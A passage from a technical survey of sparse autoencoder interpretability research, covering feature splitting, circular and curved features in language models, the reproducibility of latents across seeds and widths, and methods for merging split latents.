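In the artificial data, a mixed latent is an error because the researchers built the vectors from separate features. Shi and colleagues reply that a language model may have mixed the features itself. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, for example, networks with too few dimensions stored two correlated features along the single direction (a + b)/√2. An SAE latent with that direction would not match the list of input features, but it would describe the network correctly.

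The reply applies most directly to hedging, where the evidence from language models shows only that latents change when the dictionary grows. The "short" latent is a harder case because deleting its "starts with S" component changed the model's answer, which means later layers use that direction. But the experiment does not show whether the network stores "starts with S" as a separate feature or as a fixed part of its direction for "short".

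Variation in strength could help distinguish these possibilities. If the "starts with S" part and the rest of the "short" direction varied independently across contexts, no single feature direction could describe both. If their ratio never changed, the two descriptions would fit the activation vectors equally well.

A gap in when a latent fires can be a problem even if the network itself mixed the features. Someone who relies on the "starts with S" latent to find S words will miss "short" either way.

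## Concepts that occupy a curve or a subspace

In the examples so far, each feature had one direction, and only its strength varied. But some concepts have many values in a natural order, such as the day of the week, the year or the temperature. Along a single direction, Monday and Sunday would lie at opposite ends, although they are neighbours in the week. A circle keeps each day next to its neighbours but takes two dimensions. An SAE has to represent this two-dimensional feature with latents that each have only one direction.

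### Seven days on a circle

Suppose that a network spaces the seven days equally around a circle of radius 1. Counting from Monday as 0, day k has the coordinates

(cos(360°k/7), sin(360°k/7))

These two numbers describe every day exactly. An SAE's activations cannot be negative, so a simple way to supply both numbers is to use four latents, one for each end of each axis. An alternative is to have one latent per day, pointing straight at that day. Both dictionaries reconstruct every day perfectly:

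| Dictionary | Latents | Average L0 | Average L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends of two axes | 4 | 1.86 | 1.27 |
| One latent per day | 7 | 1 | 1 |

With the four latents, Monday needs only one because it lies on an axis, but every other day needs two. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower with seven latents, even though the feature has only two dimensions. An ordinary encoder can produce the seven-latent code. A day's vector has a dot product of 1 with its own latent's direction and at most 0.62 with any other, so a threshold between these values leaves only that day's latent active.

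The cosine similarity between the directions of such latents falls as the days get further apart, from 0.62 for neighbouring days to −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart. This pattern distinguishes them from latents that share a parent and have perpendicular offsets of equal length, which are all equally similar to each other.

If the value can fall anywhere on the circle, seven latents are no longer enough for exact reconstruction. With evenly spaced latents and only one active at a time, the average squared error is 6.4 per cent of the vector's squared length for seven latents, 1.7 per cent for 14 and 0.4 per cent for 28. Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter, so a wider dictionary can always reduce the error by splitting the circle further. Endless splitting can therefore come from a real continuous feature as well as from noise.

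### Circles of days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for multi-dimensional features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They had to exclude planes that merely contain two one-dimensional features, such as latitude and longitude, which may vary independently. They therefore counted a feature as multi-dimensional only if no rotation or shift could separate it into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Real data seldom meet this definition exactly, so they scored how close each candidate came.

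Engels and colleagues expected the sparsity penalty to give a two-dimensional feature many latents with similar directions, as in the seven-day example, so they grouped latents by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2, three groups formed circles, one of days in calendar order, one of months and one of the years of the twentieth century. Mistral had circles of days and months. Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents, the day, month and year circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score combining the two parts of the definition. They found few other shapes they could interpret and did not know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

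They then tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, so a model can have the circles without being able to do this arithmetic.

In the two larger models, the researchers edited the activation vector on the token naming the starting day or month. They moved its position on the circle to that of another day or month and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. Editing the plane they had found by grouping SAE latents also worked. In layer 8 of Mistral, it brought the average score difference between the original and new answers to −2.01, compared with −2.58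 for a plane fitted directly to the activations.

These edits show that the model can get the starting day from the circle, but not that it adds days by moving around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a different method in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the intermediate result into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases, and never answered with a month.

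The addition takes place at the last token in layer 18, where a probe could not find a circle for the answer. That circle appeared reliably only in layers 22 to 25. The addition uses circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than months. Feucht and colleagues studied a different model from Engels and colleagues, and mainly a different token. Like Engels and colleagues, they found circles at the token that names the starting month. Their result therefore narrows the earlier claim without contradicting the editing experiments.

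### One feature in a plane, or several

A circle alone does not show that a network has a two-dimensional feature, because a circle can also form when the network has a separate one-dimensional feature for each month. Prieto and colleagues found a circle of months in word counts, and they also trained small networks to compress 12 artificial features whose correlations followed a cycle. Networks with a ReLU and fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Those with six to ten dimensions arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and those with twelve gave each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others.

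The activation vectors may not be enough to determine which description is right. If only one day is active at a time, seven on-off features with directions around a circle produce the same seven vectors as one two-dimensional feature. The editing experiments have the same limitation, because moving a vector from Monday's position to Thursday's is the same change under either description.

Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement reflects which features occur together. If it does, the network may have compressed several correlated features, each recording whether something is present. If it doesn't, the network may be storing a quantity required for a calculation. They trained a network to predict the relative positions of 1,000 American cities, showing it each pair only once so that no cities were correlated. A linear probe could still predict the coordinates of cities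 left out of the probe's training data, with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the coordinate directions reduced the network's accuracy from 98 to 93 per cent, while removing them reduced it to 22 per cent. The test is inconclusive for the months, because neighbouring months do occur together in text.

If a model represented values between the days, that would suggest it treats the day as a continuous quantity. Engels and colleagues found some evidence of this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" moved the vector towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. But Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, not a Ring*, 2026) found that clock times moved the vectors in Llama 3.1 8B by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved them about as far.

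In prompts that asked for an hour, the researchers also moved the day's vector halfway to the next day along the circle. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push outside the plane, in a direction that separated early from late times, changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore has a direction for the time of day that is almost perpendicular to the circle.

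Uncertainty about the day did not produce vectors between the days either. For a sentence such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vectors stayed close to the line from the centre to one of the days, whereas both a continuous ring and a sum of two weakened day features would place them between the two. When the sentence favoured neither day, the vectors were 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than when the day was certain.

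Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. As part of their evidence, they found that the model's later activations changed little when they moved a vector near a day, but changed quickly when they moved it between days. They caution that researchers do not yet fully understand why such stable regions form. The seven states could still be values of one two-dimensional feature, because the definition of such a feature does not require continuity. But if the model uses no values between the days, describing it with one latent per day omits little about which days the model can represent.

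### A curve for counting characters

Stronger evidence that a model can represent a quantity along a curve comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how it predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track the number of characters since the last break, compare it with the width of earlier lines and determine whether the next word will fit, but it receives only tokens, which don't come with character counts.

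The researchers averaged the activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variation. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985 by using one direction in which the curve advances, but that direction does not capture the curve's full shape.

The dictionary, from a 10-million-latent relative of the SAE, had ten latents for positions along the curve. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widened at higher counts. At most counts, two latents were active, and their relative strengths indicated where the count lay between their positions. Together, the ten latents reconstructed the curve closely, with slight kinks near their directions. In some dictionaries, latents for the same count also split by line width.

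Removing the six-dimensional subspace strongly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Changing the count within that subspace could change whether the model broke the line.

The model uses the curve in three steps:

1. An attention head compares the current count with the width of earlier lines, which lies on a similar curve. Its weights rotate the curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The best-matching directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.25 before this step and almost 1 after it. The head therefore responds when the line is nearly full, whatever its width.
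2. Several heads do this with different offsets. One head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the sum of their outputs distinguishes the two.
3. Later layers represent the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that do not.

A one-dimensional representation would not allow the first step, because a linear operation can only stretch or shift positions on a line, and the product of two positions keeps growing instead of peaking when they match. Keeping 150 counts distinguishable on a line would also require some very long vectors. The curve is a compromise between a line and giving each count its own perpendicular direction, which would take 150 dimensions.

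The same rotation works for many widths, which suggests the model treats the count as a quantity rather than a set of unrelated labels. Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two valid descriptions of one representation, but found the curve made the calculation much simpler to explain.

### Three ways to cover a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a curve:

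| Name | Latents involved | What one latent represents |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A small fixed group that spans the curve's subspace | A coordinate used along the whole curve |
| Shattering | Nearly separate groups for different parts | One part of the curve |
| Dilution | Many overlapping groups, with no small group sufficient | A mixture of parts, some of which other latents also cover |

One latent per day is an example of shattering. The ten character-count latents also specialise in parts of the curve, but their ranges overlap.

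Bhalla and colleagues first trained SAEs on artificial mixtures of known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. The SAEs shattered the shapes when only a few latents could be active at once, and captured them with small groups of latents when a moderate number could. When many could be active, redundant latents became active too, resulting in dilution.

They then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 64, 128 or 256 active latents, and analysed the SAEs that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. For concepts such as colours, temperatures and years, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the reconstruction. The reconstruction kept improving well after they had added more latents than the concept had dimensions. They concluded that the dictionaries were in the dilution regime, but this result is an average over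 concepts and SAE designs and may not hold for every concept or design.

Individual latents still specialised. In the plane of the days, different latents responded most strongly near different days. Among the latents for calendar years, some tracked the last digit and became active at every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade. Looking at one of these latents alone would reveal only a fragment of the representation. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that different training runs may cover the same curve with different but equally good sets of latents. They also grouped latents by their activation patterns, as a later section describes.

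### What remains of the linear representation hypothesis

Engels and colleagues separate the hypothesis into two claims, that each feature lies along a line and that an activation vector is a sparse sum of features. They question only the first. In their version,

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

where fᵢ can be a list of several numbers and the columns of the matrix Vᵢ span the feature's subspace. For a day of the week, f would contain the cosine and sine from the earlier example. The features still add up, and a linear probe can still read each coordinate.

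The weak form of the hypothesis, that some concepts have their own directions, is therefore unaffected. The strong form may be false because it gives every feature a single direction. Counting the six coordinates of the character-count curve as six features would preserve the strong form, but this is hard to justify because they all depend on the same count and do not vary independently. The circle of days is a weaker counterexample, since it may consist of seven one-dimensional features that share a plane.

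## Tests of whether the network or the dictionary did the splitting

If a network represents commas and full stops separately, the separation should show up in more than one SAE. Training again from different random weights should give the same latents, and a wider dictionary should still contain them. The latents should also change the network's predictions in different ways. And when researchers build artificial data from features they have chosen, the method should recover those features. Each test rules out some explanations and leaves others open:

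| Result | What it counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The latents recur across random seeds | Fragments that depend on the starting weights | Combinations that the training objective always favours |
| The latents recur in wider dictionaries | Fragments peculiar to one width | Combinations favoured at every width tested |
| The latents have different effects on the output | Fragments that differ only by noise | Whether the latents also share a general feature |
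| The SAE recovers known features in artificial data | Faults that appear even in simple conditions | Whether a real network's features resemble the artificial ones |

Finding the same split latents in several training runs doesn't prove that the network did the splitting. In the punctuation example, combined directions such as (c + u₁)/√2 had a lower sparsity penalty than separate latents for c and u₁. The penalty favors the combined latents in every run, so they could recur each time without any latent representing the general feature separately. A failure to recur isn't conclusive either, because two runs can cover the same part of activation space with different directions.

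### Moving latents between dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a wide dictionary contains anything besides finer versions of a narrow dictionary's latents. The researchers moved latents from one SAE into another and measured the change in reconstruction error, a method they call stitching. This is possible because an SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents. They applied stitching to eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents each.

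Adding a latent lowers the error if it supplies something the narrower SAE lacks, but raises it if the reconstruction then includes the same component twice. In the two narrowest dictionaries, cosine similarity predicted fairly well which would happen. Latents from the wider SAE tended to lower the error if their similarity to every latent in the narrower one was below 0.7. Leask and colleagues call these latents novel, and they made up 657 of the 1,536 latents in the wider SAE. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the narrower SAE had similarities of only about 0.3.

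Adding all the novel latents to the 768-latent SAE cut its squared error by almost 10 per cent. The 1,536-latent SAE's error was about 18 per cent lower than the smaller SAE's original error, so the novel latents account for roughly half the difference.

The remaining latents had close counterparts, so the researchers swapped them in groups, removing the old latents as they added the new ones. The swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents, but the paper's figures are inconsistent about whether the swaps also reduced the error. If the sparsity penalty drives splitting, one would expect the wider SAE to represent similar information with fewer active latents. Some of the wider SAE's latents also resembled several of the narrower SAE's latents, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

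These results show that the narrow dictionary didn't fully describe the activation vectors, but they don't show that each novel latent is a feature of the network. A latent can also lower the error by reconstructing noise, as in Makelov and colleagues' random dictionary.

### An SAE trained on decoder directions

If a wide dictionary's latents are combinations, it should be possible to decompose them. Leask and colleagues treated the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 SAE as data and trained a second SAE to reconstruct them. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, with an average of four active per direction, and explained 55.47 per cent of the directions' variance.

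The meta-SAE decomposed the direction of a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. To check such decompositions, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of the parts and asked it to pick the original latent from five candidates. It was right for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The meta-SAE's latents also resembled those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, which suggests that the wide dictionary had combined directions that a narrower one kept separate.

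In the punctuation example, a single meta-SAE latent along c would explain half the squared length of each combined direction. The other half would be a real sub-feature (u₁, u₂ or u₃), whereas in a dictionary that had split one feature by fitting noise, it would be noise. The 45 per cent of variance that the meta-SAE left unexplained could therefore contain real sub-features or noise. Because the meta-SAE limits the number of active latents, its training also favours combining directions, so the parts it finds may not be elementary.

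Leask and colleagues define canonical units as unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units). They conclude that no single dictionary width gives such units, since narrow dictionaries miss information and wide ones contain combinations of smaller units. They recommend choosing the width that suits the task.

The evidence covers two fairly small language models and no very large dictionaries, and Leask and colleagues leave open whether another method could find canonical units. Another limitation is that the experiment hardly varied how many latents were active on each input. The GPT-2 SAEs all used the same sparsity penalty, and their average L0 stayed between about 35 and 44 while the width grew more than a hundredfold.

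### Training again from another seed

Leask and colleagues also compared GPT-2 SAEs of equal width. For 94 per cent of the latents, the other SAE had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. Their SAEs saw the same text in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents one to one, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and decoder direction both matched those of the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. The shared fraction was 42 per cent for SAEs with about 32,000 latents on a layer of Pythia 160M, and 30 per cent for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B.

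Even with nine training runs on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of a run's latents appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the latent matched to it in another run had a similarity of only 0.10.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on a layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they estimated the chance that another run would contain a latent with a similar decoder direction, again using a threshold of 0.7. Of the latents, 52 per cent reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent of them. The average chance of reappearing, about 75 per cent, is the fairest number to compare with the two-run results.

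Much of the disagreement between the studies probably comes from the kind of SAE they used. Leask and colleagues used ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, whereas the low numbers come from TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active on each input. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on their GPT-2 layer, 81 per cent of the latents were stable and almost none were unstable. But those SAEs described the activations less well, explaining 83 per cent of the variance compared with 89 per cent for TopK at a similar L0.

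Paulo and Belrose also found less agreement in wider dictionaries, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones. A wider dictionary has more latents for rare properties, so the share with a match can fall even as their number rises. For example, 30 per cent of 131,000 latents is about 39,000, while 42 per cent of 32,000 is about 14,000, though these two dictionaries belong to different models. The pairing method seems to matter little, since both seed studies found nearly the same results when they instead paired each latent with its nearest neighbour.

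Matches between published dictionaries can also mislead. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so similarities between them may partly come from that shared seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues also measured how much the latents matter to the model by removing some from an SAE's reconstruction, putting the result back into GPT-2 and recording the change in prediction loss. Removing stable latents increased the loss far more than removing unstable ones, even when they removed four unstable latents for each stable one to allow for the unstable latents' lower activity. Unstable latents, which differ between runs, therefore have little individual effect. But the researchers grouped latents by stability, not by the concept they came from, so the experiment does not show whether the fragments of one concept have different effects.

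### Different directions in the same subspace

A latent can fail to reappear even when another run has captured the same information. Suppose that one SAE has latents along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has latents along

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

Each set consists of three perpendicular unit vectors, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine similarity between a vector in one set and a vector in the other is 2/3, so at a threshold of 0.7 the two SAEs share no latents.

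Gerasimov and colleagues produced a similar effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. The directions of eighty features were spread through the whole space, and those of another twenty lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds almost always recovered each of the eighty. The latents for the twenty in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly, although those features were real.

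In GPT-2, the unstable latents of different runs occupied much the same subspace. Its leading directions, calculated from one run, described the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as those of the same run. But the subspace filled 59 to 65 per cent of the layer's dimensions, as measured by effective rank, compared with about 80 per cent for stable latents. A random subspace of about that size would capture about 60 per cent of a typical vector's squared length, so some of the overlap is unsurprising. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that a shared subspace explains every unstable latent.

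When a split concept's fragments change with the random seed, they may still come from a real multi-dimensional feature, such as a circle or curve. If so, comparing the subspaces the fragments span would be a better test than matching the fragments one by one.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a unique set of features exists. They assume that a model's representations are sums of at most K active features, whose directions differ enough for their values to be recovered. If the features also occur in every combination of K, then any smaller dictionary that reproduces the representations exactly must sometimes use at least 2K active latents. They call the original features atomic.

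Their main theorem concerns dictionaries too small to hold every atomic feature. Let pᵢ be the probability that feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities for all features outside the m most common. A well-trained dictionary with m latents recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C does not depend on m. The reason is that a dictionary of the m most common features would have an error of at most about T(m), so a well-trained one cannot afford to misrepresent a feature much more common than that. The guarantee is modest. If the probabilities fall as 1/i², the number of features it covers grows only as the square root of the width, although the researchers recovered many more in simulations.

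The theorem leads to three predictions:

1. Many latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one.
2. SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both.
3. A large enough SAE should have latents for both parent and child features, even if the parent disappeared at an intermediate width.

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two models that turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. At a similarity threshold of 0.7, about 70 per cent of the decoder directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. The figure for principal component analysis was usually close to zero and never above 15 per cent.

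Texts beginning with the letter "a" gave an example of the third prediction. The table shows how often the best latent for "begins with a" was active on texts with four different openings:

| Width | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle width, three other latents covered most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" texts, and each contained part of the general "a" direction. At the largest width, the general latent and all four specific ones were present. If splitting only produced finer fragments, the general latent should not have reappeared.

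The recovery was not due to width alone. The researchers allowed 32 active latents per text in their smaller SAEs and 128 in the two largest, and the dip disappeared when they allowed 128 at every width. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents, which would agree with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments on L0. This also offers a different explanation for the combinations that Leask and colleagues found at a nearly constant L0. But both seed studies found that allowing more active latents made TopK dictionaries less reproducible.

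A threshold of 0.7 is also too low to tell pure latents from mixed ones. The combined direction (c + u₁)/√2 has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with both c and u₁, so it would count as a match for either. For parents and children, the theory guarantees only that latents will respond to the right inputs. It does not determine their directions, because the child latent can include part of the parent's direction without changing the reconstruction, as in absorption. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on the activation vectors inside language models.

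### High scores from nearly random dictionaries

Recognisable meanings and good benchmark scores are weaker evidence than they appear. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared ordinary SAEs with restricted ones on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B. In one restricted version, the decoder directions were random and never changed. In another, training could move each direction only slightly, keeping its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

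The slightly movable dictionaries came close to the fully trained ones. In one comparison on Gemma, they explained 79 per cent of the variance instead of 85 per cent. In another, their latents scored 0.88 for interpretability instead of 0.90. They did at least as well on a test of causal editing, which changes one fact about a city, such as its country, while leaving its other attributes alone. The completely fixed directions did worse, explaining 58 per cent of the variance and scoring about 0.6 instead of 0.7 on editing.

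The "nearly random" dictionaries could still learn a good deal, because a direction that starts perpendicular to a real feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it under the 0.8 rule. The comparison shows that the scores are not proof that an SAE has recovered real features, but ordinary SAEs may still recover some. The editing test also uses a set of latents chosen from tens of thousands, and together the chosen latents may produce a change that no single one represents.

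Seed stability provides a check that these scores do not. If two latents started from unrelated random directions and each moved as far towards the same feature as the 0.8 rule allows, their similarity would be only about 0.36. The stable latents in GPT-2 are therefore unlikely to be random directions that training only slightly adjusted. When Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although the latents could still get high interpretability scores.

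Stability doesn't guarantee that an SAE recovers the true features, and small details of the method can affect how many it recovers. In artificial data with 3,200 equally common features, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which applies TopK's limit on average over a batch of inputs, recovered three. With more realistic differences in frequency, TopK recovered 43 per cent, and every design tested found almost only the most common features. A real but rare sub-feature could therefore have no latent.

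### What a causal test would measure

On Shi and colleagues' scale, the strongest claims about a feature require an intervention. For split latents, that intervention would have to separate what the fragments share from what distinguishes them.

Researchers could estimate the shared direction from the comma and full-stop latents, then check it on question marks. Subtracting it from each latent's direction would leave a remainder specific to that mark. They could then edit the network's own activation vectors in two ways:

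| Edit | One feature, split by the SAE | Separate features only | General and separate features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the shared direction | Every mark loses the same effect | Each mark loses part of its own effect | Every mark loses the common effect but keeps its own |
| Replace the comma's remainder with the full stop's | No more change than a random edit of the same size | Predictions move towards those after a full stop | Predictions move towards those after a full stop |

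The researchers would measure changes in next-token probabilities, such as the probability of a capital letter. They would need to choose the directions before measuring, compare them with random ones, and repeat the test with dictionaries trained with other seeds and widths. A null result would be hard to interpret, because later layers might recover the lost information from elsewhere in the network.

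Three experiments have covered parts of this test, but none of them exchanged the remainders of latents split from the same concept. Chanin and colleagues tested a shared direction in their work on the "short" latent, Makelov and colleagues edited the order of the names in GPT-2, and Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of latents. The upper- and lower-case L latents in Gemma-2-2B would be good candidates for the exchange. If the model has a general "starts with L" feature, exchanging their remainders should leave its answer about the first letter unchanged. Any effect on capitalization would be evidence that the two latents represent real sub-features.

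## How split latents are merged after training

A researcher who needs a punctuation detector can use the comma, full-stop and question-mark latents together without knowing whether the network or the SAE separated them. Merging changes neither the network nor the SAE. The researcher chooses a measure of similarity, groups the latents, builds one unit from each group and tests it. Choosing the measure is harder than it looks, because two natural measures give fragments of one concept a similarity of zero.

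### Three measures of similarity

Suvorikova and colleagues define three measures, each of which is a cosine. Decoder similarity is the dot product of two decoder directions of length one. Co-activation compares the latents' activations zⱼ and zₖ over many inputs:

ρ = E[zⱼzₖ] / √(E[zⱼ²] E[zₖ²])

where E stands for the average over inputs. It is 1 if the two activations are always proportional and 0 if the latents never fire together.

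Causal similarity compares the latents' effects on the network's output. For each input, one subtracts latent j's contribution zⱼdⱼ from the activation vector and records the resulting change eⱼ in the output, such as the change in the score of every possible next token. The similarity is then

E[eⱼ · eₖ] / √(E|eⱼ|² E|eₖ|²)

These measures can give opposite results. Two latents may point in the same direction but never fire together, or be perpendicular but always fire together. Nearly parallel latents can also have opposite effects. Suppose two latents point along u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, so their cosine similarity is 0.98. If later layers respond only to v, the two latents push the output in opposite directions. Averaging them would cancel v and leave only u, which has no effect on the output.

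### Why siblings look unrelated

A comma latent and a full-stop latent never fire on the same token, so their co-activation is zero. Their causal similarity is also zero, because on every token at least one of them is inactive, and removing an inactive latent has no effect.

Suvorikova and colleagues also study a first-order version of causal similarity, which treats the output as changing in proportion to small changes in the activation vector. If the output responds to a given change in the same way on every input, then

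first-order causal similarity = ρ × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ)

where J is the matrix that converts a change in the activation vector into a change in the output. Since a cosine lies between −1 and 1, this similarity can't be larger in size than the co-activation. If J varies between inputs, a weighted form of co-activation sets the limit, and that is zero for siblings too.

The cosine in this formula can still be informative when ρ is zero. Take the earlier example of three latents along (c + uᵢ)/√2, in which the SAE combined a general punctuation feature c with a specific feature for each mark. Suppose that c changes the output by an amount g, that each uᵢ changes it by an amount s, and that all these changes are perpendicular. The cosine between the effects of two siblings is then

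g² / (g² + s²)

The similarity between the comma and full-stop latents' effects on later layers is 1 if those layers use only the general feature the latents share, and 0 if they ignore it. The decoder similarity is 1/2 in both cases. Comparing effects doesn't require the latents to fire together, but it assumes that the network responds to a given change similarly on commas and full stops.

### Linking siblings through a broader latent

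A narrower dictionary may have a single latent for all punctuation, which fires together with each fragment. As in the idealised split described earlier, the co-activation between this latent and a fragment is the square root of the fragment's share of the latent's energy (its average squared activation). With three equal fragments, this is √(1/3), or about 0.58.

With 30 equal fragments, each fragment's co-activation with the broad latent falls to 0.18, so a fixed threshold could reject every member of a large family. The sum of the squared co-activations is a better guide. For latents that never fire together, this sum is at most 1, and it reaches 1 only if some weighted sum of their activations exactly reproduces the broad latent's activation. Three fragments at 0.58 and thirty at 0.18 both give a sum of about 1.

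Decoder directions can also link siblings through a broad latent. If the three marks are equally common, the best direction for a single punctuation latent is c + (u₁ + u₂ + u₃)/3. Its cosine similarity with each sibling is 0.82, while the similarity between siblings is only 0.5. Leask and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7, which would connect all three siblings to the broad latent but not to each other. They used such connections to form the groups that they swapped between dictionaries.

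Connected groups can grow too large. If a "blue square" latent connects to both "blue" and "square", the group may include the latents for every other blue thing and every other square. A broad latent may also blend unrelated features, in which case it links latents that should stay separate.

Suvorikova and colleagues avoid a fixed threshold by using optimal transport, which finds the way to move material between two sets of places with the smallest total penalty. Each latent in one SAE supplies an amount equal to its share of the dictionary's total energy, and each latent in the other SAE must receive its own share. Moving one unit from latent j to latent k adds a penalty of 2(1 − ρ). In the idealised split, if commas account for half of the broad latent's energy, that half goes to the comma latent. Transport can also represent absorption. If "short" accounts for 10 per cent of a general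 "starts with S" latent's energy, the ideal plan sends that 10 per cent to the "short" latent that has absorbed it.

In a full dictionary, all the latents compete for the same partners, so the shares are less clear-cut. Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs with 64 latents on a very small model trained on children's stories. Two latents from different training runs both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan sent 98.75 per cent of the first latent's energy to the second, but this made up only 54.76 per cent of the second's energy. The first may therefore be a narrower version of the second.

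Such matches depend on the text. Between stories about animals and stories about families, the shares differed significantly in 91 of 120 tests. The least active latents were also the hardest to match. In larger models, those that together held 10 per cent of the energy accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the transport cost. Since splitting often produces rare latents, the fragments may be among the latents this method matches worst.

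### What a single direction keeps

Once the latents are in a group, the simplest unit is a single direction. In the punctuation example, the activation vector on a mark is c + uᵢ, with a squared length of 2. If the three marks are equally common, the best single direction is the average of the siblings' directions, which is proportional to

c + (u₁ + u₂ + u₃)/3

This vector has a squared length of 1 + 1/3. After scaling it to length one, the squared projection of each mark's activation vector onto it is 4/3, so the direction keeps two thirds of the energy. Its cosine similarity with the true parent c is

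1 / √(1 + 1/3) ≈ 0.87

No other combination of the three siblings comes closer to c, because equal weights leave the smallest possible remainder of the specific features. With n siblings, the cosine is 1/√(1 + 1/n) and the fraction of energy kept is (1 + 1/n)/2:

| Siblings | Cosine with the parent | Energy kept |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 55% |
| 30 | 0.98 | 52% |

Merging a larger family of latents gives a better estimate of the general parent feature but reconstructs the activation vectors less well. Both effects occur because the specific features, which hold half of the energy, average out as the family grows. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to whether a merge has found the parent feature.

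Weighting the siblings by frequency also makes the estimate worse. If commas, full stops and question marks make up 50, 40 and 10 per cent of the marks, the weighted average shifts towards the comma latent, and its cosine with c falls to 0.84.

Averaging works much less well if each latent has only a small component along the parent. In the "short" latent described earlier, the part along "starts with S" was only about an eighth as long as the rest. If other words had similar latents with perpendicular remainders, it would take about 290 of them for the average to reach a cosine of 0.9 with the parent.

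Subtracting one sibling from another gives

d₁ − d₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2

As in the word analogies, this leaves only the contrast between commas and full stops. Three siblings have two independent contrasts, which together with the average can represent everything the three directions can.

The merged unit also needs an activation, which can be the sum of the siblings' activations. Since the siblings never fire together, the sum is active whenever any one of them is. A researcher who only wants to find punctuation can use the sum alone and leave the decoder directions separate.

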